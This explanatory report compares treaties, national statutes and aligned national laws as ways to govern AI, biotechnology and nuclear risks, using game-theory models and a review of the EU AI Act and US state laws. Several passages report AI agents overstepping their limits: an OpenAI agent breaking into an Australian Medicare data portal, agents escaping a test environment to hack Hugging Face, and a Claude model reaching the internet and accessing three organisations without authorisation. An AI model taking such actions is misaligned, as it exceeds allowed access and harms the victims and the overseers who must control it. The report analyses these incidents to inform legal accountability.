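# International, comparative and national law as ways to govern transformative technologies

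## What are the three routes, and how can they be compared?

Transformative technologies are those that could greatly affect society or security. The main examples, nuclear technology, biotechnology and advanced AI, can all do harm far outside the country that develops them. States can respond through law in three ways. They can make binding agreements with one another (the international route), pass their own laws (the national route), or study one another's laws and bring their own into line (the comparative route). Choosing among these routes means choosing a venue, the legal level or body that makes and enforces a rule, such as a treaty organisation, a national legislature or a court.

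Some legal researchers treat these technologies as parts of one field. *Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda on protecting future generations, includes AI and synthetic biology (designing and building organisms or their parts) among its four focus areas.

### A breach that crossed a border

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself, broke into an Australian government website. The American developer OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then took both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This account comes from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which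 the trade magazine Information Age compiled from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

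Australian law was the obvious candidate. Australia's computer-crime offences extend to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so they could apply wherever OpenAI's servers were. The obstacle was proving fault. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie gave unauthorised access to restricted data as an example of a relevant offence, but explained that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or person that deployed the agent had the required state of mind, even if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. In November, reporters asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law. He did not answer directly, according to Information Age's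 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

American law offered little more. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI transparency laws, but these require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", meaning events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose several other attacks by its agents that year. Criminal charges also looked unlikely. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) cites legal experts who expected an extremely high burden of proof, since nothing suggested that developers had designed their models to hack other networks.

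The closest thing to an applicable treaty was the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, to which both countries belong. It requires its members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers. The treaty therefore has the same difficulty about intent as Australian law.

### Treaties, custom and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it. Consent usually takes two steps. A government's representative signs the text to show support, and the state later ratifies it, which binds the state. Many constitutions require a vote before ratification; in the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve. A state that has signed but not ratified must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. States that did not sign at the start can usually join later in a single step, called accession.

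Even ratification has no effect until the treaty enters into force, and each treaty sets its own conditions for that. The Budapest Convention needed five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and reached that number in 2004. The United States signed it on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in 2006. A demanding condition can delay a treaty indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all ratify it, and it is still not in force.

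States can also leave treaties. Most modern ones contain a withdrawal clause with a notice period, which is about three months in the Budapest Convention. Withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but does not excuse earlier breaches.

Treaties like the Budapest Convention place duties on states, so OpenAI could not have broken it. To bind companies and individuals, a government normally has to pass a national law. In Australia and Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until parliament legislates. American courts apply some treaty provisions directly, but a criminal prosecution there needs a statute. The United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but Congress did not make it a federal crime for private persons to develop such weapons until 1990. A state that fails to legislate may breach its obligations to other states even though the company has broken no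 law.

Custom is the other main source of international law. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and do so because they regard it as legally required. It binds every state, including new ones, except a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Because states don't have to sign it, a customary rule reaches more of them than most treaties do. But it is also vague, because it has no agreed text and lawyers must infer it from what governments do and say.

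Soft law consists of declarations, codes and standards that states or firms endorse without legal obligation. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged risks from the most capable AI models. Governments can agree on such texts within months because a breach has no legal consequence. Some soft law later becomes treaty or customary law, but much of it does not.

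### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

A customary rule that bears directly on dangerous technology requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in another. Its classic source is a dispute over a large metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. From the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter travelled down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in the American state of Washington. The farmers had poor prospects in court, because British Columbia's courts did not hear claims about damage to foreign land and Washington's had no jurisdiction over the company. The two governments took up the matter and agreed in 1935 to send it to arbitration.

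In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the case is of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal also prescribed how the smelter had to operate from then on, with instruments to monitor the fumes. It found hardly any international precedent, so it drew on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. The case could proceed only because Canada had agreed to take part.

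Later courts turned this into a general duty of due diligence. A state must do what a responsible government could reasonably do, but it is not automatically liable if harm still occurs. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained about a mill on the Uruguayan bank of a shared river. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly but had not breached its duty to prevent pollution. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the court applied the duty to climate change and called the standard of diligence stringent.

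The duty is fairly definite for a laboratory that works with engineered pathogens. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on hazardous activities under which a state should authorise such work in advance, assess the risk to other countries and warn them of an emergency without delay. States have never turned the articles into a treaty. After an outbreak, the injured state would also have to prove where the pathogen came from, and the other state would hold most of the evidence.

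An AI breach fits less well. The Commission's articles cover only harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity, and it is doubtful that copied files qualify. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace; in 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a version of it as a voluntary norm. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen below the threshold of seriousness anyway. Australia would also have needed a court to hear its claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985. How far the duty extends to the gravest risks is an open research question. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project, which published the agenda by Winter and colleagues, was still asking which existing rules of international law address existential risk and what they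 oblige states to do.

### The instruments of national law

National law has courts with compulsory jurisdiction and officials who can enter a building, both of which international law mostly lacks. Its basic instrument is the statute, an act of the legislature that sets duties and often creates a regulator. A statute may require a licence for activities such as running a reactor or holding a listed pathogen. Licensing applies before any harm occurs, but only to activities that someone thought to list. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls listed pathogens and toxins. Beyond that program, there is no single overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

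Liability works after the event, by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. A negligence claim requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability requires proof only of the harm and its cause. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive whom Tucker interviewed, hesitantly compared an AI developer to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. His comparison relies on negligence, but the common law holds the keeper of a wild animal liable even if the lock was sound. Under either standard, someone has to sue. Hugging Face, an AI platform that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026, chose not to, as *Media Monitor* notes.

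Criminal law adds punishment and usually requires proof of a guilty mind, which was the obstacle in the Australian case. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. They let a state slow the spread of a technology to others, but do little to control how its own firms use it at home.

Australia's plans after the breach combine several of these instruments. The government announced a dedicated regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. An official review, whose recommendations the government accepted, also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the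 harm. This would remove the problem of intent, because prosecutors would examine the company's precautions and would not need to prove what the agent intended.

When a private dispute involves several countries, courts use a body of rules called conflict of laws to decide which of them may hear the case and which country's law governs it. The rules rely on a connecting factor, such as the place of the injury. Michaels (2011), in *Global Problems in Domestic Courts*, argued that this method fails when a problem can't be separated into national parts. One of his examples is a worldwide cartel of vitamin producers. Buyers in countries such as Ecuador and Ukraine sued in the United States, and in *Empagran* (2004) the Supreme Court turned them away, on the assumption that the cartel's effects abroad were separate from its effects on American buyers. Michaels regards that assumption as plainly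 false, because in a single world market a cartel must fix prices everywhere, or customers will buy where the goods are cheaper. Some governments had fined the cartel heavily, but the Ecuadorian and Ukrainian buyers could not recover their losses anywhere.

The Medicare breach was relatively simple, with one developer and one victim. An epidemic would be much harder to divide by territory. Michaels still expected domestic courts to keep handling most such problems, because international courts are few and governments are slow to create more.

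### Comparative law as a method and as a route

Comparative law is a way of studying law. In its most familiar form, the researcher starts from a practical problem, such as who pays when a reactor leaks, and asks how different legal systems deal with it, whatever they call their rules. The results may explain why systems differ or show which solution works better, but they are not legally binding. Michaels places the method mainly within domestic law, where lawmakers who face a familiar problem look abroad for ideas.

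Comparative law becomes a route of governance only when states use it to align their laws, by copying a model or by reviewing one another's rules. For example, Britain created a "failure to prevent" offence for bribery in 2010, Australia adopted its own version in 2024, and the proposal for AI extends the idea to a new field. Each legislature decides for itself whether to keep such a law, and can repeal it without breaking a promise to the others. Alignment can also spread a weakness. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, so an intrusion that falls below the threshold in one state falls below it in all three.

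### Seven criteria

Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity that a rule applies to. The number of member states can be a poor measure of coverage, since a treaty with 150 members may not include the one country where the leading developers work. Strictness is how much the rule requires beyond what states and firms would have done anyway.

Speed is the time from recognising a problem to having a rule in force. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) still planned to use established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Seven months later it announced the new regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. That is quick compared with treaties but slow compared with the release of new models. Ease of revision is how easily a rule can be updated when the technology changes and the rule no longer fits it.

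Verification is how parties check that others are keeping a rule, for example through inspections or mandatory reports. Enforcement is the response when somebody breaks it. A rule can have verification without enforcement, as when inspectors detect a violation that nobody has the power to punish.

Legitimacy depends on whether the people a rule affects have good reason to accept it. National law gets its legitimacy from voters, which becomes a problem when the law affects people in other countries. Michaels observes that voters expect legislators to put voters' interests before those of foreigners, so a democratically made law may lack legitimacy abroad.

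The table gives what each route promises on paper. The entries are expectations to be tested against the record.

| Criterion | Treaty | National law | Aligned national laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wide, if the states that matter join | One state, plus whatever it can reach abroad | Grows state by state; may miss the unwilling |
| Strictness | Limited by the most reluctant state whose membership matters | As high as the legislature wants | Depends on the model and on local changes |
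| Speed | Slow; often years | Months to a few years | Quick for the first state, uneven after that |
| Verification | Possible across borders, if parties accept inspection | Strong at home, weak abroad | Each state checks its own firms |
| Enforcement | Weak against states; indirect against firms | Strong at home | Strong within each state, absent between them |
| Ease of revision | Low; amendments need fresh consent | High | High, but changes can pull the laws apart |
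| Legitimacy | Consent of governments | Consent of voters at home only | Consent in each state, sometimes to rules designed elsewhere |

Some of these qualities work against each other. A treaty gains coverage by admitting reluctant states, but those states then bargain its terms down. If it keeps its terms strict and leaves them out, they can free-ride on the members' restraint. How much each quality matters also depends on the risk. For a pathogen that could escape from any of several hundred laboratories, a gap in coverage may outweigh every other strength. When the danger comes from a handful of companies in one country, the strictness and enforcement of that country's law may matter more than how many other states have signed an agreement.

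## When does a risk need several states to act together?

A state's conduct often has effects on people in other states, which economists call cross-border externalities. Governments have little reason to take these effects into account. When a government spends money on laboratory safety, part of the benefit goes to foreigners who might otherwise have caught a disease. It will still spend the money if the benefit at home exceeds the cost. Separate national action fails when a measure costs a state more than that state gains from it, but less than all states together gain.

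Many of these benefits are public goods. One country can benefit from a low pandemic risk without reducing the benefit to others, and no country can be excluded from it. Each state is therefore tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. Within a country, the government can counter free-riding through taxes and regulation. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that no institution has such powers over states. An agreement between states must therefore be self-enforcing, which means that each member does better by staying in than by leaving.

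### Three types of shared good

The damage from free-riding depends on how individual contributions combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules: under a weakest-link rule the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule it equals the largest. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same division to states. This report calls the three types total effort, weakest link and single best effort.

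Greenhouse gas emissions are a total-effort problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. Cuts in some countries can also raise emissions elsewhere, as production moves to countries without limits.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism and the containment of drug-resistant microbes in this group. States have less reason to free-ride on these problems, since no other state's effort can replace their own. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating, but some poor countries lacked the means. Barrett cites estimates that eradication cost about $100 million more than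 ordinary control and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Even so, voluntary contributions came in slowly when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa.

The discovery of a vaccine depends on a single best effort. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded research on both main polio vaccines to benefit Americans, and the whole world now uses them. A good like this needs no treaty if one country's benefit exceeds the entire cost. If no country benefits that much, several must pool their money, as European states did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Otherwise the work may not happen, as has been the case with much research on tropical diseases.

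Hirshleifer concluded that public goods are less undersupplied than usual under the weakest-link rule and more undersupplied under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this prediction. This is encouraging for pathogen containment, but only where states can contribute and care about the result. A government that is too poor to run a safe laboratory, or doesn't care about the danger, still sets the level of safety for everyone.

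Some international problems, which Barrett calls coordination problems, involve almost no temptation to free-ride. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to reduce accidents in traffic with Spain, and nobody had to enforce the change. States may need to meet to choose a common standard, but once they have chosen it, each wants to follow it.

### One lax state among ten

Suppose that ten states each have an independent 2% chance per year of a catastrophic laboratory release. The probability that all ten avoid a release in a given year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one release.

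A single state that cuts its own risk to 0.1% only lowers the total to about 17%. If nine states do so, the total falls much further:

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.98) ≈ 2.9%

The tenth state now accounts for about 2 of the remaining 2.9 percentage points of annual risk. Even if the other nine closed all their laboratories, the total would still be about 2%. If the tenth state matched their standards instead, the total would fall to about 1%. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one release is about 44% if the tenth state stays lax and 18% if it matches the others.

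The nine careful states removed more than four fifths of the original risk, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem. Eradicating a disease is one, because the disease survives if even one of the ten states fails. Containment is at first closer to a total-effort problem, in which each state's improvement counts about equally, and becomes more like a weakest-link problem once most states have little risk left to remove. An agreement among nine states is therefore worth having. After that, the nine may get more safety for their money by paying for better laboratories in the tenth state than by improving their own.

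### Where frontier AI falls

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds all three types within AI safety. It treats shared standards for safety assessment as a total effort, basic safety and monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as a weakest link, and breakthroughs in safety techniques as a single best effort. Which type dominates depends largely on who can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

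If only companies in one country can build a technology, that country's law could control most of the danger. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and incentive to supply a public good whatever others do. The home state may have the power to act but too little incentive, because it receives most of the commercial and military advantage from its companies' models while part of the harm falls abroad, as it did when OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

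If companies in two or three rival states can build a dangerous technology, a state that holds back alone remains exposed to the danger from the others and may also lose the lead. Few states need to agree, but each has a strong reason to hold out. Blomquist and colleagues describe AI development as highly concentrated and note that the states with the most advanced capabilities are strategic competitors. For now, this case seems closest to the facts.

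If dozens of states or groups can build dangerous systems, the problem looks more like the example of the ten laboratories. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares coordination problems in several fields, points to two features of AI that make this more likely: software is easy to copy, and training and capabilities are hard to observe. The same model could therefore start as a problem for one or two governments and become a weakest-link problem as others learn to reproduce it.

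Safety research has different incentives from model development. A single laboratory may be enough to discover a method for proving that a system will behave as intended, and the method could then help every developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that other advances, such as better ways to interpret a model's workings, may also help make models more capable, so a state might keep them secret. Even a published method protects people only from the developers who use it, so full protection depends on every developer adopting it.

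### Why a treaty can stop at three members

States often fail to cooperate through a treaty, even when all of them would gain from restraint. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why, using a model in which each state chooses whether to restrain itself and every state benefits from each one that does.

In a simple model, ten equal states each choose whether to restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If only one state restrains itself, it ends up with 2 − 5 = −3. If all ten do, each gets 20 − 5 = 15. But whatever the others do, a state does better by 3 if it doesn't restrain itself, because it avoids the loss of 5 and gives up a benefit of only 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them than cooperation.

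| States that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | none |

Barrett assumes that treaty members decide together what to do and then keep to that decision. Two members would each lose 1 by restraining themselves, so they would agree not to. Three members would each gain 1, so they would agree to restrain themselves. None of the three would want to leave, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1.

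A fourth state has no such reason to join. It gets 6 outside the treaty but would get 3 as a member, because it would receive 2 from each of four contributions and give up 5 to make its own. If it joined anyway, any of the four could leave and raise its payoff from 3 to 6, because the remaining three would still find restraint worthwhile. The treaty therefore settles at three members, which get 1 each, and seven outsiders, which get 6 each. The ten states get 45 in total, compared with 150 under full cooperation.

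Unless every state is needed, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each state. Here the ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the stable number is three. If restraint cost 19 instead of 5, the ratio would be 9.5 and all ten states would join, because the treaty would be worthwhile only with all of them. But each would gain only 1. Barrett found that full cooperation among many states is possible mainly when there is little to gain from it.

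Members in this model always keep their promises, so the shortfall comes entirely from states that never join. Barrett argued that participation is therefore often a bigger obstacle than compliance. A punishment large enough to deter a state from leaving a treaty will normally also deter it from cheating, since the worst a cheating state can do is behave like a non-member.

### What changes the result

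Trade penalties make it costly to stay outside. In the example, an outsider saves 3 by not joining, so a penalty of more than 3 would lead it to join. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost every outsider 0.5. With three members the penalty is 1.5, so no outsider joins, but with seven it is 3.5, so every outsider has a reason to join. Barrett's 2006 chapter stresses that such a threat must be severe and credible. The parties to the Atlantic tuna convention imposed trade restrictions, so their threat was credible, but there were only about 35 parties, so non-members still had a large market elsewhere.

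A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's legal effect until enough states have ratified. Combined with the penalties above, a threshold of seven would let states commit without the risk of being stuck in a small group. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used both devices in this way. On its own, such a clause puts limited pressure on states to join, because the others can agree to go ahead without a state that refuses. If the treaty required all ten ratifications and one state refused, the other nine could still get 13 each by going ahead. The refusing state knows this, so it does not really face a choice between 15 and nothing. A high threshold can also keep a treaty out of force, as with the nuclear test-ban treaty.

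Side payments compensate states that would otherwise stay out. A fourth member loses 3 by joining, but its restraint is worth 6 to the three existing members, so they can compensate it and still gain. If the three paid all seven outsiders 3 each, every state would exercise restraint, and the payers would end up with 8 each and the others with 18 each. But every state would rather receive than pay. It is easier to settle who pays when states differ. Rich countries that had already eliminated smallpox at home could stop vaccinating once it was gone everywhere, so they had a reason to help pay for its elimination elsewhere.

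The number of suppliers also matters. If everyone who wants to build a dangerous technology needs equipment from companies in two or three states, those states can withhold it from countries that refuse basic safeguards. The suppliers then have to agree among themselves, which is difficult, but three states can sometimes sustain cooperation when ten could not. This works only while nobody else can make the equipment, and each supplier loses sales when it refuses a customer. AI chips are an obvious candidate for this approach, and their supply chain could also help with verification. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes that chain as global, so no single government can use it without others' help.

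### Testing the assumptions

Real states are far from equal. If one of the ten received 6 from each act of restraint instead of 2, it would restrain itself without any treaty, because its own benefit would exceed the cost of 5. Large states may therefore supply some protection alone. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) used a more general model and found that a large leading state tends to form a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a smaller leader forms a broader one. A small membership therefore need not mean failure, provided it includes the states creating most of the danger.

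The model also leaves out that states face this decision repeatedly, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if another defects. With ten states, a state that defects gains 3 in the first year (18 instead of 15), but it would then lose 15 every year if the treaty collapsed permanently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives a condition for when this threat works, which depends on the chance of detection. If others are certain to notice the defection, the threat deters any state that values next year's payoff at one sixth or more of this year's. If they have only a 5% chance of noticing, the state must value next year's payoff at four fifths or more.

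But the defector can expect the other nine not to carry out the threat, because they would lose 13 each by abandoning restraint altogether. Barrett therefore looked at a milder punishment, in which the others suspend their restraint for a period while the offender makes amends. During that period each of them gets 2. In a treaty of three, they would get only 1 each by forgiving the offender at once, so they are willing to punish. In a treaty of four, they would get 3 each by forgiving, so they would rather forgive. Repetition therefore leaves the limit at three states. It can also delay agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when a deal will last a long time.

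For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the costs are known, because governments disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The level of danger even determines what type of game the states are in. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers whether to start a process in which AI builds better AI, and varies a single number for the level of risk. A simple example reproduces its pattern. Suppose each of two states can start the process, which is worth 1 to the state that starts it, and each start imposes an expected loss on both states. If the loss is 0.25, both gain by going ahead. At 0.75 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by starting whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up at −0.5. At 1.5, starting harms even the state that does it, so neither needs a treaty to hold back.

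That last result changes if the second state to start adds no further danger. Neither state then wants to go first, but if one has already started, the other loses 0.5 by joining in and 1.5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both states prefer mutual restraint and will keep to it as long as each trusts the other to do the same, so an agreement would need to reassure them more than threaten punishment.

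Researchers disagree about whether greater danger makes restraint more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that pausing becomes a state's own best response once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a higher risk widens the range of conditions in which states race against their common interest, because only the winner gets the prize but every state suffers the catastrophe. Much depends on what a state expects its rival to do. If the rival will go ahead regardless, the state faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it pauses, so only the prize is left to compete for. The danger becomes a reason to stop if pausing would lead the rival to pause too.

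Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this reaction over time. Two companies choose how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when this risk is low, but a high risk makes racing unstable, and the leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research favours pausing but cannot by itself rule out a race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

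## What can national law do about risks from abroad?

When other states won't cooperate, a government can apply its own law to conduct or companies outside its territory, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. International law gives legislatures wide freedom to do this if the state has a real connection to the matter, such as harm on its territory or the nationality of the company. It is much stricter about enforcement, and police and inspectors can't act in another country without its permission. Enforcing such a law therefore depends on the company having assets, customers, staff or suppliers in the state's own territory.

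### Ways to reach abroad

The broadest basis for applying national law to conduct abroad is that the conduct has effects at home. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American appeals court held that US competition law applied to agreements that foreign companies made abroad, if the agreements were intended to affect American imports and did affect them. Australia's computer-crime offences have a similar basis. But a court also needs a defendant it can punish. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies, and none of them has stood trial.

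A state can also set conditions on access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later, with new privacy notices and age checks. This works only as long as the market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying.

A company without customers or assets in the country has even less reason to comply. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Greece, Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking EU privacy law, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers there and that EU law did not apply to it. The Dutch authority said that earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct, and began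 examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

Liability suits let victims enforce the law themselves. Victims need a court with jurisdiction over the defendant, and either assets within that court's reach or a foreign court willing to enforce the judgment. Courts often enforce foreign awards of damages but generally refuse to collect another state's fines, so a private plaintiff can sometimes collect money from a company when a regulator cannot. Victims can also sue where the company is based, but the court may decline the case. After a gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the Indian government sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. A judge sent the case to India in 1986, and the parties settled for $470 million in 1989.

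Export controls restrict foreigners' access to what they need to build a technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under its "foreign direct product rule", it also claims control over some chips made abroad with American technology or software. Foreign factories comply largely because they can't easily replace American equipment and know-how. Export controls become less effective when buyers can find substitutes or smuggle in the restricted goods. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government applied export controls to two AI models made by the American developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, blocking non-US citizens' access to them.

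Finally, a state can regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Since 1977 the United States has punished American companies for bribing foreign officials. This method needs the least foreign help, and it could be especially effective for frontier AI because many of the leading developers have their headquarters and staff in the United States. But the home state may have too little incentive to use it.

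### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI mainly through market access. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply to AI systems, which combine a model with other software, when people in the EU use only the output. An American developer with EU customers must comply, but one that stays out of the EU market may have no duties under the Act.

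The duties depend mainly on how much computation a developer used to train the model. CSIS describes two tiers. Above 10²³ operations, the developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can place a smaller model in the upper tier if it considers the model dangerous enough. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to comply, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it.

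These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the AI Office can now demand documents, access a model to test it and order a company to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

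Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Next Web notes that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

The first test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.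 The Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting about loss of control.

In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

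### The dispute over research

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research.

Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that both exclusions are narrow. It is hard to claim that a company developed a general-purpose model solely for science, because such a model has many uses. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place on a small scale and under controlled conditions. It is hard to call conditions controlled if an agent gets onto the internet.

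Pistillo also argues that the exclusion for testing ends when a company starts using a model for its own work. The Act treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can be for the developer's own use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts part of this argument, stating that internal use can count as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

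This argument may fail on geography, however, because the Act's definition refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and an agent that works for OpenAI in the United States may not qualify. The Commission might do better to start with the models that both companies already sell in Europe. A developer must manage the risks of such a model over its whole life cycle, including its development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But the duty applies to a particular model, so a company could reply that an unreleased model was not yet covered. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision, probably years after the events.

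### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents.

The American laws cover fewer models than the EU's. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, made by OpenAI and xAI. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where only the EU's stricter duties apply. Outsiders can only estimate these figures, however, and Anthropic has published a compliance framework under SB 53 without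 having a model among the three.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if there is an imminent threat to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
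| Independent evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Annual audits from 2028 |
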